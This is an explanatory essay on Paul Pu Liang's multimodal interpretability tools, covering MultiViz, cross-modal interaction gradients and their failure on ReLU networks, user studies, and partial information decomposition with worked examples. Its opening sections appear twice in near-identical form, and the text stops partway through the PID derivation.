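# Paul Pu Liang on interpreting and measuring multimodal AI: MultiViz and partial information decomposition

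## What Liang wants from interpretability and measurement

Multimodal models are machine learning systems that make predictions from two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, images, audio, video, tables and medical time series. A hospital model might estimate a patient's risk of death from vital signs over time and a table of background data. A sentiment model might combine a speaker's words, face and voice. Many of these models work well, but their users usually can't tell how a model got from its inputs to a given prediction. Two tools from the machine learning researcher Paul Pu Liang are meant to help. MultiViz displays how a trained model reaches a prediction. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Liang and his collaborators adopted from information theory, measures how the information needed for a task is spread across the inputs.

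Liang is an assistant professor in the MIT Media Lab and MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and directs the Multisensory Intelligence research group there, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Paul Pu Liang*. He finished a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024, advised by Louis-Philippe Morency and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Both tools come from his doctoral work on how models learn from several modalities at once.

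### Why the output is not enough

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a banana and asks "what colour is the banana?", and the model correctly answers "yellow". It may have used the pixels that show the banana. But if questions about bananas in the training data nearly always had the answer "yellow", it could have answered from the question alone, whatever the photograph showed. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases if most of the bananas in the test photographs are yellow too. The difference shows up when someone gives the model a photograph of a green banana, which may not happen until the model is in use.

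Researchers call this sort of shortcut a unimodal bias. In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) cite earlier visualisation work that found unimodal biases in visual question answering and gender biases in image captioning.

Liang uses two datasets of questions about images throughout his experiments, and both make it harder for a model to take the shortcut of answering from the question alone. VQA 2.0 uses photographs. Its makers paired the same question with different images that call for different answers, so a yellow banana and a green one could both come with the same question about colour. If every question came with two such photographs, a model that ignored the images could get at most one of each pair right. CLEVR uses computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. A typical question asks for the colour of the object that has the same shape as the tiny yellow shiny one, and general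 knowledge about the world doesn't help answer it. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced their PID estimators in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, consider CLEVR the better balanced of the two. A balanced dataset makes the shortcut less effective, but it doesn't show whether a particular model took it on a particular question.

There is a further complication, which is that a model can use both inputs and still not combine them in any interesting way. A sentiment model might compute one score from the words and another from the voice, then add them up. In the MultiViz paper, Liang and colleagues use the term cross-modal interaction for whatever a sum like this cannot reproduce. A model $f$ has an interaction between inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ if there are no functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ for which

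$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2).$$

The definition comes from older statistical work on non-additive effects. Suppose a sentiment model outputs +2 for kind words in a warm voice and −2 for the same words in a mocking voice. For neutral words, the same change of voice only moves the score from +1 to 0. If the model simply added a score for the words to a score for the voice, changing the voice would shift the total by the same amount whatever the words were. Here the shifts are 4 and 1, so the model has a cross-modal interaction, which seems to pick up sarcasm.

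Answering the banana question properly also requires an interaction between the question and the image. The colour of those pixels matters because the question is about the banana's colour. If the question were "how many bananas are there?", the same pixels would affect the answer differently.

### Information in bits

PID builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit. Before a fair coin lands there is exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Someone who has a perfect copy of the result has no uncertainty left, so the copy carries 1 bit of information about the coin. A second, unrelated coin leaves the uncertainty where it was, and carries 0 bits. There are cases in between: a copy that is wrong 11% of the time carries about half a bit. In symbols,

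$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ at the start and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains, on average, once $X$ is known.

In Liang's work $Y$ is the target, such as the correct answer to a question, and the modalities take the place of the copy. Suppose the question asks what color a banana is, and nine bananas in ten in the dataset are yellow and the rest are green. Someone who has read the question but not seen the picture has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and that is the most the picture can add. If the makers of the dataset now balance it so that half of the bananas are green, the picture can add up to a full bit. A good answer now depends more on the picture because the data changed, even though the question and the models are the same.

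For two modalities, PID splits the total information into redundancy, which either modality supplies alone; uniqueness, which only one of them supplies; and synergy, which appears only when both are seen together. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives examples of each. A smile during an obviously funny joke is redundant with the words. A medical sensor may supply information that no other sensor does. Sarcasm is often synergistic, since it lies in the mismatch between what someone says and how they say it.

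In the PID paper, Liang and colleagues stress that the interactions they measure are properties of the data, present before anyone trains a model. They can also measure a model by substituting its predictions for the correct answers. MultiViz always requires a trained model. A dataset can contain a great deal of synergy even when a model trained on it relies on the question alone, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

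### The case for understanding and measuring

In the MultiViz paper, Liang and colleagues give three ultimate goals for this kind of research: letting stakeholders see how a model behaves, helping them debug it, and promoting trust in it. They note that multimodal models are spreading into healthcare, robotics and other practical settings, but most are neural networks whose internal steps people can't interpret. Someone who understood how a model reaches its decisions could, they argue, work out what it is good for and where it fails, and then deploy it more reliably.

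I think these aims differ in how well they support that conclusion.

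## What Liang wants from interpretability and measurement

Multimodal models are machine learning systems that make predictions from two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, images, audio, video, tables and medical time series. A hospital model might combine a patient's vital signs over time with a table of background data to estimate the risk of death. A sentiment model might combine a speaker's words, face and voice. Many of these models work well, but their users usually can't tell how a model got a given prediction from its inputs. Interpretability research tries to make the inner workings of trained models understandable, and the machine learning researcher Paul Pu Liang has built a tool for this, MultiViz, which displays how a multimodal model reaches a prediction. A second tool uses partial information decomposition (PID), which Liang and his collaborators adopted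 from information theory, to measure how the information for a task divides between the inputs.

Liang is an assistant professor in the MIT Media Lab and MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and directs the Multisensory Intelligence research group, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Paul Pu Liang*. He finished a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 under Louis-Philippe Morency and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. Both tools come from his doctoral work on how models learn from several modalities at once.

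### Why the output is not enough

Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a banana and asks "what colour is the banana?", and the model correctly answers "yellow". The model may have used the pixels that show the banana. But if questions about bananas in the training data nearly always had the answer "yellow", it could have given the same answer from the question alone, whatever the photograph showed. Test accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases if most of the bananas in the test photographs are also yellow. The difference shows up when someone tries a green banana, and the model may already be in use by then.

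Researchers call this sort of shortcut a unimodal bias. In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) cite earlier visualisation work that found unimodal biases in visual question answering and gender biases in image captioning.

Liang's experiments with both tools include two datasets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, that make the shortcut of answering from the question alone harder to take. VQA 2.0 uses photographs, and its makers paired the same question with different images that call for different answers, so the question about colour could come with both a yellow banana and a green one. If every question came with two such photographs, a model working from the question alone could get at most one of each pair right. CLEVR uses computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. A typical question asks for the colour of the object that has the same shape as the tiny yellow shiny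 one, and general knowledge about the world doesn't help answer it. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider CLEVR the better balanced of the two in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, the paper that introduced their PID estimators. A balanced dataset makes the shortcut less successful, but it doesn't show whether a particular model took it on a particular question.

There is a further complication, which is that a model can use both inputs and still only add up their separate effects. A sentiment model might compute one score from the words and another from the voice, then output the total. In the MultiViz paper, Liang and colleagues use the term cross-modal interaction for whatever a sum like this cannot reproduce. A model $f$ has an interaction between inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ if there are no functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ for which

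$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2).$$

The definition comes from older statistical work on non-additive effects. Suppose a sentiment model outputs +2 for kind words in a warm voice and −2 for the same words in a mocking voice. For neutral words, the same change of voice only moves the score from +1 to 0. If the model were adding separate scores for words and voice, the change of voice would shift the total by the same amount for any words. Here the shifts are 4 and 1, so the model has a cross-modal interaction, which seems to pick up sarcasm.

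Answering the banana question properly also requires an interaction between the image and the question. The colour of those pixels matters because the question is about the banana's colour. If the question were "how many bananas are there?", the same pixels would affect the answer differently.

### Information in bits

PID builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit. Before a fair coin lands there is exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Someone who has a perfect copy of the result has no uncertainty left, so the copy carries 1 bit of information about the coin. A second, unrelated coin leaves the uncertainty where it was, and carries 0 bits. There are cases in between: a copy that is wrong 11% of the time carries about half a bit. In symbols,

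$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ at the start and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$.

In Liang's work $Y$ is the target, such as the correct answer to a question, and the modalities take the place of the copy. Suppose the question asks what color a banana is, and nine bananas in ten are yellow and the rest are green. Someone who has read the question but not seen the image still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the image can add at most that much information. If the dataset's makers balance it so that half of the bananas are green, the image can add up to a full bit. A good answer then depends more on the image, even though only the data have changed and not the question or any model.

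With two modalities, it also matters where the information comes from. PID splits the total information into redundancy, which either modality supplies alone; uniqueness, which only one supplies; and synergy, which appears only when both are present. In his doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Liang gives examples of each. A smile during an obviously funny joke is redundant with the words. A medical sensor may supply information that no other sensor does. Sarcasm can be synergistic because it depends on a mismatch between what someone says and how they say it.

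PID therefore starts from data, while MultiViz needs a trained model. Liang and colleagues stress in the PID paper that the interactions they measure are properties of the data and exist before anyone trains a model, though they can also measure a model by substituting its predictions for the correct answers. A model trained on a dataset with a great deal of synergy can still rely on the question alone, so measuring the data can't replace inspecting the model.

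### The case for understanding and measuring

In the MultiViz paper, Liang and colleagues say this kind of research ultimately aims to let stakeholders see how a model behaves, help them debug it, and promote trust in it. They note that multimodal models are spreading into healthcare, robotics and other practical settings, and that most are neural networks whose internal steps people can't interpret. They argue that someone who understood how a model reaches its decisions could work out what it is good for and where it fails, and could then deploy it more reliably.

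The three aims don't support that conclusion equally well. Debugging supports it most directly, because finding and fixing a fault makes the model better. Seeing how a model behaves helps if the display matches what the model computes. Trust supports the conclusion less clearly, because a user may come to trust a model whose explanations look sensible, and if the model is unreliable, the extra trust does harm.

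The PID paper is more narrowly technical. Liang and colleagues ask how to quantify the interactions that a multimodal task requires, and which models are best suited to capturing them. Its practical use is mostly in choosing a model. They mention fairness and privacy at the end, among directions for future work, where they write that guarantees for both "can be particularly impactful" but don't offer any themselves.

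Liang's thesis brings the two papers into one programme. Liang organises the first half around three questions a practitioner might ask: what interactions are in my data, what interactions do different models learn, and which models suit my data? The PID work supplies the measurements, and MultiViz lets people check whether a trained model has learned the interactions they wanted. The thesis also presents a training method that captures both shared and unique information, and a way to estimate how much a model would gain from an extra modality before anyone has collected labelled data for the combination.

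Liang also ties measurement to trust in the thesis. He and his collaborators used the PID methods in case studies on mental health and cancer prognosis, and he reports that the domain experts appreciated the transparency, "resulting in trust and adoption in real-world practice". This is encouraging, but it is one sentence in a summary of contributions, with no figures and no account of what the experts would have done otherwise. It supports the idea that clinicians and researchers like to know why someone recommends a model to them, but it doesn't show whether their trust was well placed.

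Liang links interpretability to safety most strongly in the closing chapter, where he argues that people have to be able to interpret what happens inside a model before they can safely use it in settings such as healthcare. This makes interpretability a precondition for safe use. Liang doesn't say that a model is safe once someone has explained it, and that wouldn't follow, because a clear explanation might well reveal that the model is unfit for use.

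His other research also treats fairness, privacy and robustness as problems that need their own methods. In one project surveyed in his thesis, he and his collaborators predicted adolescents' daily mood from what they typed on their phones and how they typed it. The models often captured the user's identity as well. Knowing this was useful but didn't protect users' privacy, so the team had to test separate techniques for obscuring identity while keeping the predictions accurate. When Liang discusses safety in the thesis, he means similar concerns, such as social bias in language models, use in medicine, and robots that act in the physical world. These concerns are about particular systems and settings, and don't amount to a position on catastrophic risk from AI.

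### How Liang puts it now

Measurement is easier to find than interpretability in Liang's public summaries since he moved to MIT. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the next decade under the headings of sensing, science and synergy. Under science, he calls for "a principled science for quantifying multimodal heterogeneity and interactions", which is close to the original PID project. (Heterogeneity means the ways in which modalities differ.) He has also continued the technical work, and his September CV (Liang, 2025) lists a new paper on estimating PID with normalizing flows, a type of neural network that models probability distributions.

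The PID paper treats synergy as a quantity in bits. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* later uses the word more broadly, for combining modalities to produce "intelligent capabilities greater than the sum of their parts" and for cooperation between humans and AI. A PID estimate can't measure synergy in this broader sense, so the two senses are worth keeping separate.

Much of Liang's recent emphasis is on building more capable systems. The abstract for a January 2026 talk, NTU's *New Advances in Multimodal Reasoning by Professor Paul Liang* (2026), is about benchmarks and training for models that reason over text, images, audio, video and sensors. Another abstract, MIT CSAIL's *Foundations of High-Modality Multisensory AI*, treats the study of how modalities interact as a way to build AI that handles many of them.

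Responsible deployment remains a stated aim. On a personal page from 2024, Liang listed fairness, robustness, trust, privacy and efficiency among the future group's concerns. The Multisensory Intelligence Group now talks about quantifying and mitigating problems of bias, fairness and privacy, designing systems with the people they affect, and developing policies for deployment. Interpretability and measurement alone could not cover all of this. The 2024 thesis is still the best source for an explicit argument that interpretability must come before safe use.

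### The cautions in MultiViz's ethics statement

In the ethics statement of the MultiViz paper, Liang and colleagues say that tools like theirs can help people understand and trust models "as a step towards reliable real-world deployment", but they also list reasons for caution.

Liang and colleagues cite two problems with existing explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that leading methods can disagree. If one method highlights the banana as the reason a model answered "yellow" and another highlights the table under it, the user has no simple way to tell which to believe. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) found that explanations of visual question answering models did not help people predict the models' answers and failures. The second finding is more damaging, because a person who has understood a model should at least be able to predict it better. Liang and colleagues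 made such prediction a central test in their own user studies.

MultiViz relies on gradients to find cross-modal interactions. A gradient measures how much an output changes in response to a very small change in an input. The ethics statement also acknowledges doubts about whether gradients are faithful, meaning whether they reflect what the model really computes. For example, a model may be so certain of "yellow" that slightly altering the banana's pixels barely changes the output. The gradient is then close to zero, which suggests that those pixels don't matter, even though painting the whole banana green would change the answer.

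A display that shows few cross-modal interactions is also hard to interpret, because some tasks don't need them. To match images to captions, for example, a model often only has to link one word to one region of the image. So a lack of interactions may mean that the model is weak or just that the task is easy. In principle, PID could help by estimating the synergy in the data, which would give the user some idea of what to expect.

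Another problem is the amount of information MultiViz can show. It can display features, the individual numbers in a model's internal representation, from any layer of the network, and each feature comes with its own set of example images. A large model has far more features than anyone could look through. Liang and colleagues concede that past a certain point more information "is probably not useful and may overwhelm the user".

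Finally, it is hard to tell whether an interpretation is good. According to the ethics statement, judgements of interpretability are subjective, and what people want from it varies between fields and over time. In his thesis two years later, Liang still lists the accuracy of interpretations as an open problem, and a worse one for modalities other than language and vision. Anyone can check whether a highlighted patch of a photograph contains a banana, but a highlighted stretch of a sensor reading means very little to most people, who may be unable to tell if it is the wrong one.

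## Inspecting a trained model with MultiViz

MultiViz explains one prediction at a time, in four stages that cover the importance of each part of the input, the interactions between modalities, the features inside the model, and how those features add up to an answer. Liang and colleagues tried it on eight models and six datasets, on tasks including answering questions about images, guessing a film's genre, and making predictions from hospital records. Most of its methods already existed, but Liang and colleagues added a new gradient for cross-modal interactions and a single display that puts the stages together.

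### Importance of each input part

MultiViz starts with one modality at a time and scores each part of it, such as a word or an image patch. It can use any of three established methods. The simplest is the gradient of the output with respect to that part. LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much adding a part changes the output, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

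These methods don't always agree. Suppose a model computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ stands for a word and $x_2$ for a patch of an image. If both equal 1, the output is 9. The gradient is $2 + 4x_2 = 6$ for the word and $3 + 4x_1 = 7$ for the patch. Shapley values that start from zero are 4 and 5, because the word adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, and the patch adds 3 or 7. They sum to the output, and they split the 4 from the product term equally between the two inputs. But neither pair of scores tells the user that there is a product term.

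### Cross-modal interactions

To find the product term, MultiViz offers two older methods and the new gradient. Hessel and Lee introduced the older of the two, EMAP, in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020). EMAP builds the closest additive imitation of a model over a set of examples. It runs the model on every pairing of a text with an image, including pairs that don't belong together. It then averages the output for each text over all the images, and for each image over all the texts:

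$$\hat f(x_1, x_2) = \bar f(x_1, \cdot) + \bar f(\cdot, x_2) - \bar f,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over all pairings. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example can each be 0 or 1, the model's four outputs are 0, 2, 3 and 9, and EMAP's are −1, 3, 4 and 8. Each is off by 1, and this gap is the part of the model that no sum can imitate. The method is expensive on large datasets, since 1,000 examples make a million pairings.

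Hessel and Lee found that, on all but one of the datasets they tested, the best model and its EMAP imitation agreed on the most likely label in more than 95% of cases on average. So a model whose architecture allows interactions can still gain almost nothing from them.

DIME, which Liang helped develop, applies the same idea to a single prediction. It separates the model's output into EMAP's additive part and the remainder, then runs LIME on each. For the banana question, a user would get one set of highlights for what the image contributes alone and another for what it contributes in combination with the question.

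The new method is a second-order gradient. The user picks a part of one modality, such as the word "banana". MultiViz takes the gradient of the output with respect to that word, and then measures how this gradient changes with each part of the image. In the example,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 2 + 4x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = 4.$$

The terms $2x_1$ and $3x_2$ have both dropped out, leaving only the interaction. Without the product term, the mixed derivative would be 0. The method doesn't require mismatched pairs, and it can show which region of the image interacts with which word.

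### When a zero doesn't mean additive

Liang and colleagues say that second-order gradients are necessary and sufficient for recovering cross-modal interactions. By this they mean that an additive model has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere, while a model with an interaction has a nonzero one somewhere. The claim about additive models is right, and the claim about interactions is right for smooth functions. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope in $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, so changing $x_1$ has the same effect whatever $x_2$ is, and the function is additive.

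But many neural networks aren't smooth. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

When each input is either 0 or 1, the output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An additive function that gives 0 in the other three cases must also give 0 when both inputs are 1, so this function has an interaction. Yet its mixed derivative is zero on each of its two flat pieces, which meet along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The slope in $x_1$ does depend on $x_2$, but it changes only on that line, where the derivative doesn't exist. EMAP detects this interaction easily, since it predicts 0.75 when both inputs are 1 and the true output is 1.

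The function is also a standard component of neural networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, however strongly its inputs interact. This problem was known before MultiViz. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which proposes a related method for measuring interactions, recommends replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus while computing the explanation. With the standard softplus, the mixed derivative of the example above is 0.25 along the crease and positive on either side.

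This matters for one of MultiViz's own results, on MIMIC, a dataset of intensive-care records. Liang and colleagues found only zeros when they computed second-order gradients, and concluded that the model's cross-modal interactions were negligible. According to their code page, the model comes from the code for *MultiBench* (2021), an earlier benchmark from the same group. In that code, one encoder reads the patient's measurements over time, and another reads a table of background data. The model then joins the two encodings end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, the head, to get a prediction.

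The whole model isn't piecewise linear, because the encoder for the measurements over time is a gated recurrent unit, which uses smooth curves. But the two modalities only meet in the head, and the head uses leaky ReLUs, a variant that also consists of two straight lines. Write the encodings as $z_1(x_1)$ and $z_2(x_2)$ and the head as $h$. For single numbers, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x_1} \cdot \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z_1 \partial z_2} \cdot \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x_2},$$

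and the middle factor is zero wherever it exists. The same thing happens with longer encodings. The model's scores would therefore have given zeros whatever the model had learned, and the result says nothing about whether its interactions are negligible. They may well be, given what Hessel and Lee found elsewhere. The code page lists a script for running EMAP on this same model, which would be a real test.

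Using probabilities instead of scores wouldn't solve the problem. The function that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear, so it would usually produce nonzero mixed derivatives even if the scores were additive. To interpret the second-order gradient, a user needs to know which output it was computed on and what kind of layer joins the modalities. Most recent models join them through attention, which multiplies numbers from one modality by numbers from the other, so the architecture doesn't force the models' mixed derivatives to be zero.

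### Features and the final prediction

The later stages examine the model's features, usually those in the layer just before the output. MultiViz has two ways to find out what a feature responds to. Local analysis treats the feature as if it were the model's output and highlights the parts of the current image and question that affect it. Global analysis searches the dataset for the examples that activate the feature most. If those examples all contain questions about colour, the feature probably relates to colour.

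The last stage connects features to answers. MultiViz fits a linear model that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A user who wants to know why a model answered "yellow" then sees a list of features and weights short enough to inspect one by one. But the list comes from a simplified version of the model's final step, so it doesn't explain what the original model did when the two produce different answers.

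### What users could do with it

Liang and colleagues tested whether the display helps people predict the answers of LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about images. The questions came from VQA 2.0. Some users saw only the importance scores from the first stage, and others saw progressively more. Their accuracy was 55.0% with the first stage alone and 81.7% with all stages.

Accuracy rose to 65.0% once users could see cross-modal interactions, then fell to 61.7% when local feature analysis was added. That fall could easily be chance. Each setting had 60 answers, from three users and 20 items, so the number of matching answers fell only from 39 to 37. The overall rise, from 33 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Liang and colleagues also tested the full display on 100 items and got about 80% accuracy.

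The study also tested two partial displays. Users who saw the prediction weights and the global examples, but not the earlier stages, matched LXMERT 71.7% of the time. Those who saw local analysis instead of the global examples matched it 51.7% of the time. In interviews, users said the global examples were particularly useful. The samples are again small, but it seems plausible that people learn more about a feature from other examples than from another set of highlights.

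The study shows that the full MultiViz display is better than a small part of it, but it's harder to say how much better it is than no display, because no group saw only the image and the question. Most items had four possible answers, so random guessing would give about 25%, but people could do better without MultiViz by answering the question themselves, since a correct answer would match LXMERT's whenever LXMERT was right. The study also doesn't test the second-order gradient, because the cross-modal display for LXMERT was DIME.

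In another study, Liang and colleagues asked people to name the concept behind a feature. This task has no set of correct answers, so they measured how confident people were and how well they agreed. They scored agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With local analysis alone, alpha was 0.18 and average confidence was 1.7 on a five-point scale. When people also saw global examples and their highlights, alpha rose to 0.69 and confidence to 4.5.

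In a third study, people sorted models' mistakes by cause: the model had misread one of the inputs, failed to connect them, or read and connected them correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. For LXMERT's mistakes, alpha was 0.05 without MultiViz and 0.67 with it. For an older model on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes, it rose from 0.14 to 0.60.

These are large improvements in agreement, but they don't show that people's judgments were accurate. Everyone in the MultiViz group saw the same highlights, and the display separates a prediction into much the same steps as the categories. Misleading highlights could mislead everyone in the same way. The results do show that MultiViz gives people a shared basis for discussing a model, which they clearly lacked without it.

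### Checking the highlights

Liang and colleagues also compared the cross-modal highlights with annotations that show which object or region a phrase refers to. On CLEVR, they used MDETR, which answers almost all of the dataset's questions correctly, and CNN-LSTM-SA, a baseline from the original CLEVR paper. On a measure that counts the top two matches, the highlights agreed with the annotations 80.7% of the time for MDETR and 32.7% for the baseline.

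One would hope for that result if the highlights are faithful, since a model that gets nearly everything right is probably relying on the right objects. But the annotations record what a model should use, which may differ from what it does use. The baseline's low score could mean that MultiViz correctly showed it relying on the wrong objects, or that the highlights don't work well on that model.

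The results on Flickr-30K, a dataset of captioned photographs, are much weaker. The highlights matched the annotations 44% of the time for a model called ViLT and 35% for CLIP, while random matching would give 34%. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end, so it may never link particular words to particular regions, or the method may be missing the links. Either way, a user who looked at CLIP's highlights would learn almost nothing about which words go with which regions. I take the CLEVR result as evidence that the highlights can work on clean scenes with a strong model, but I wouldn't assume that they work on photographs.

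### A bug in the colours

The most convincing use of MultiViz is a debugging case. Liang and colleagues looked for the five features that were most active when LXMERT made mistakes on VQA 2.0. When they examined these features through local and global analysis, two of the five turned out to respond to questions about colour. The model did especially badly on blue. Among items where "blue" was either the correct answer or LXMERT's answer, it was right only 5.5% of the time. (This way of counting makes the figure look worse than ordinary accuracy would, since it includes every item where the model wrongly said "blue".)

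The highlights suggested that LXMERT often focused on the right object but still got its colour wrong. Liang and colleagues then read through the code and found the cause. The version of LXMERT they had taken from Hugging Face, a popular library of models, swapped the red and blue values of every pixel before the image reached the model. A blue car became a red one. A yellow banana would have become cyan, because yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so if LXMERT still answered "yellow", it can't have got that answer from the colour of the pixels.

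Using MultiViz, the researchers learned that colour was the problem and that the fault probably wasn't in how the model located objects. That gave them enough reason to read the code, where they found the bug. Someone who had sorted the errors by answer might also have noticed the problem with blue. Still, the bug was real and in widely used software, and the researchers found it by using the tool as they recommend.

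Liang and colleagues had also tried to repair the model by training it further on examples chosen with MultiViz's help. Accuracy on the targeted kind of item rose by 30.5 points, compared with 1.4 points when the examples were chosen at random. Over the whole test set, the gains were 1.2 and 0.3 points. The analysis was good at picking out useful training examples, though most of the benefit stayed within the targeted group. Retraining is also a roundabout way to fix swapped colours, because the model has to learn that red means blue. According to the code page, disabling a single line turns the bug off.

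### Reading features in newer models

All of these results are on models from 2017 to 2022, which suit MultiViz better than current models do. MultiViz needs a categorical output, such as a choice from a fixed list of answers. A generative vision-language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, so there is no single score to explain. MultiViz also needs gradients, which users can't get from a model they can only reach through a company's website or API.

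Reading individual features is harder now too. A single number inside a large model often responds to several unrelated things, in which case the examples that activate it most may have no common theme. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state $x$ as a much longer list of features, most of them zero:

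$$E(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}).$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of those features. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the network is trained to rebuild $x$ accurately while using as few features as possible. The hope is that each feature will stand for one thing. MultiViz also uses sparsity, but only when it connects features to answers, and it leaves the features themselves unchanged.

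The method carries over to generative models because it works on internal states and doesn't need a fixed list of answers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes exploratory experiments on how image and language representations align in LLaVA 1.5, a model that writes text about images. Because the internal states of large vision-language models are highly entangled, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) looks for features that keep the same meaning in both modalities.

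Researchers can also steer a model by turning one of these features up or down and watching how the output changes. This tests a feature's name more directly than asking people whether they agree on it. If turning up a feature named "yellow" makes the model describe a green banana as yellow, the name is probably about right.

Sparse autoencoders don't replace the cross-modal stage of MultiViz. A feature that responds both to a picture of a banana and to the word "banana" shows that the model has a shared concept, but not that there is an interaction in Liang and colleagues' sense, where the picture changes how the model uses the word.

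## Computing redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

An obvious way to measure the information that two inputs share about a target is to extend mutual information to three variables:

$$I(X_1;X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) - I(X_1;Y \mid X_2).$$

The three-way information is the information that $X_1$ carries about the target, minus what $X_1$ adds for someone who already knows $X_2$. If the inputs duplicate each other, $X_1$ adds little and the result is positive. But the result can also be negative, for example if the inputs are two fair coins, each 0 or 1, and the target is their XOR, which is 1 when they differ. Either coin alone carries 0 bits about the target, but it adds 1 bit for someone who already knows the other. The three-way information is then −1 bit, which makes no sense as an amount of shared information.

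Three-way information equals $R - S$, redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel out. Suppose each input contains the result of a shared coin flip and of a private flip of its own. If the target includes the shared result and whether the private results differ, there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The three-way information is then 0, the same as for two inputs unrelated to the target.

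Williams and Beer proposed PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) to keep these quantities apart. The four parts have to satisfy

$$R + U_i = I(X_i;Y) \quad \text{for each input } i = 1, 2,$$
$$R + U_1 + U_2 + S = I(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

The data fix the right-hand sides, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Defining one of the parts determines the others. Williams and Beer defined redundancy. Liang and colleagues use a later definition, from *Quantifying Unique Information* by Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2014).

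### Re-pairing the inputs

This definition compares the real data with hypothetical data in which each input keeps its relation to the target, but the inputs may be paired differently. In a dataset of questions about images, one could shuffle which image goes with which question among the examples whose answer is "yellow", then do the same for every other answer. Each answer would still come with the same images and the same questions, so each input alone would be as informative as before. But a question about a banana might now come with a picture of a taxi, and any information that depended on the question matching the image could disappear.

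Write $p$ for the real distribution and $\Delta_p$ for the set of all distributions $q$ that keep $q(x_1,y) = p(x_1,y)$ and $q(x_2,y) = p(x_2,y)$. Let $q^*$ be the member of this set with the least joint information. Synergy is how much more joint information the real data carry:

$$S = I_p(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_{q^*}(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

Uniqueness is the information that one input still adds to the other under the pairing that makes it most dispensable. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that $q^*$ is such a pairing, so one search is enough:

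$$U_1 = I_{q^*}(X_1;Y \mid X_2).$$

The definition assumes that redundancy and uniqueness depend only on how each input relates to the target, and that only synergy depends on how the inputs occur together. This assumption is reasonable, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

### AND and XOR by hand

In another example with two fair coins, the target is the AND function, which is 1 only if both coins are 1. The target is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and seeing both coins removes all of it. Someone who sees only the first coin knows the target is 0 if that coin is 0, but if the coin is 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so each coin alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the target.

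The next step is to find the pairing with the least joint information. When the target is 1, both coins must be 1, so there is nothing to rearrange. When it is 0, one can pair zeros with zeros and ones with ones:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Real probability | After re-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

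Each coin has the same relation to the target as before. But the coins are now always equal, so the second adds nothing to the first, and the joint information falls to 0.31 bits. It can't go lower, because two inputs together can't carry less information than one of them alone. So $S = 0.81 - 0.31 = 0.5$, $U_1 = U_2 = 0$ and $R = 0.31$.

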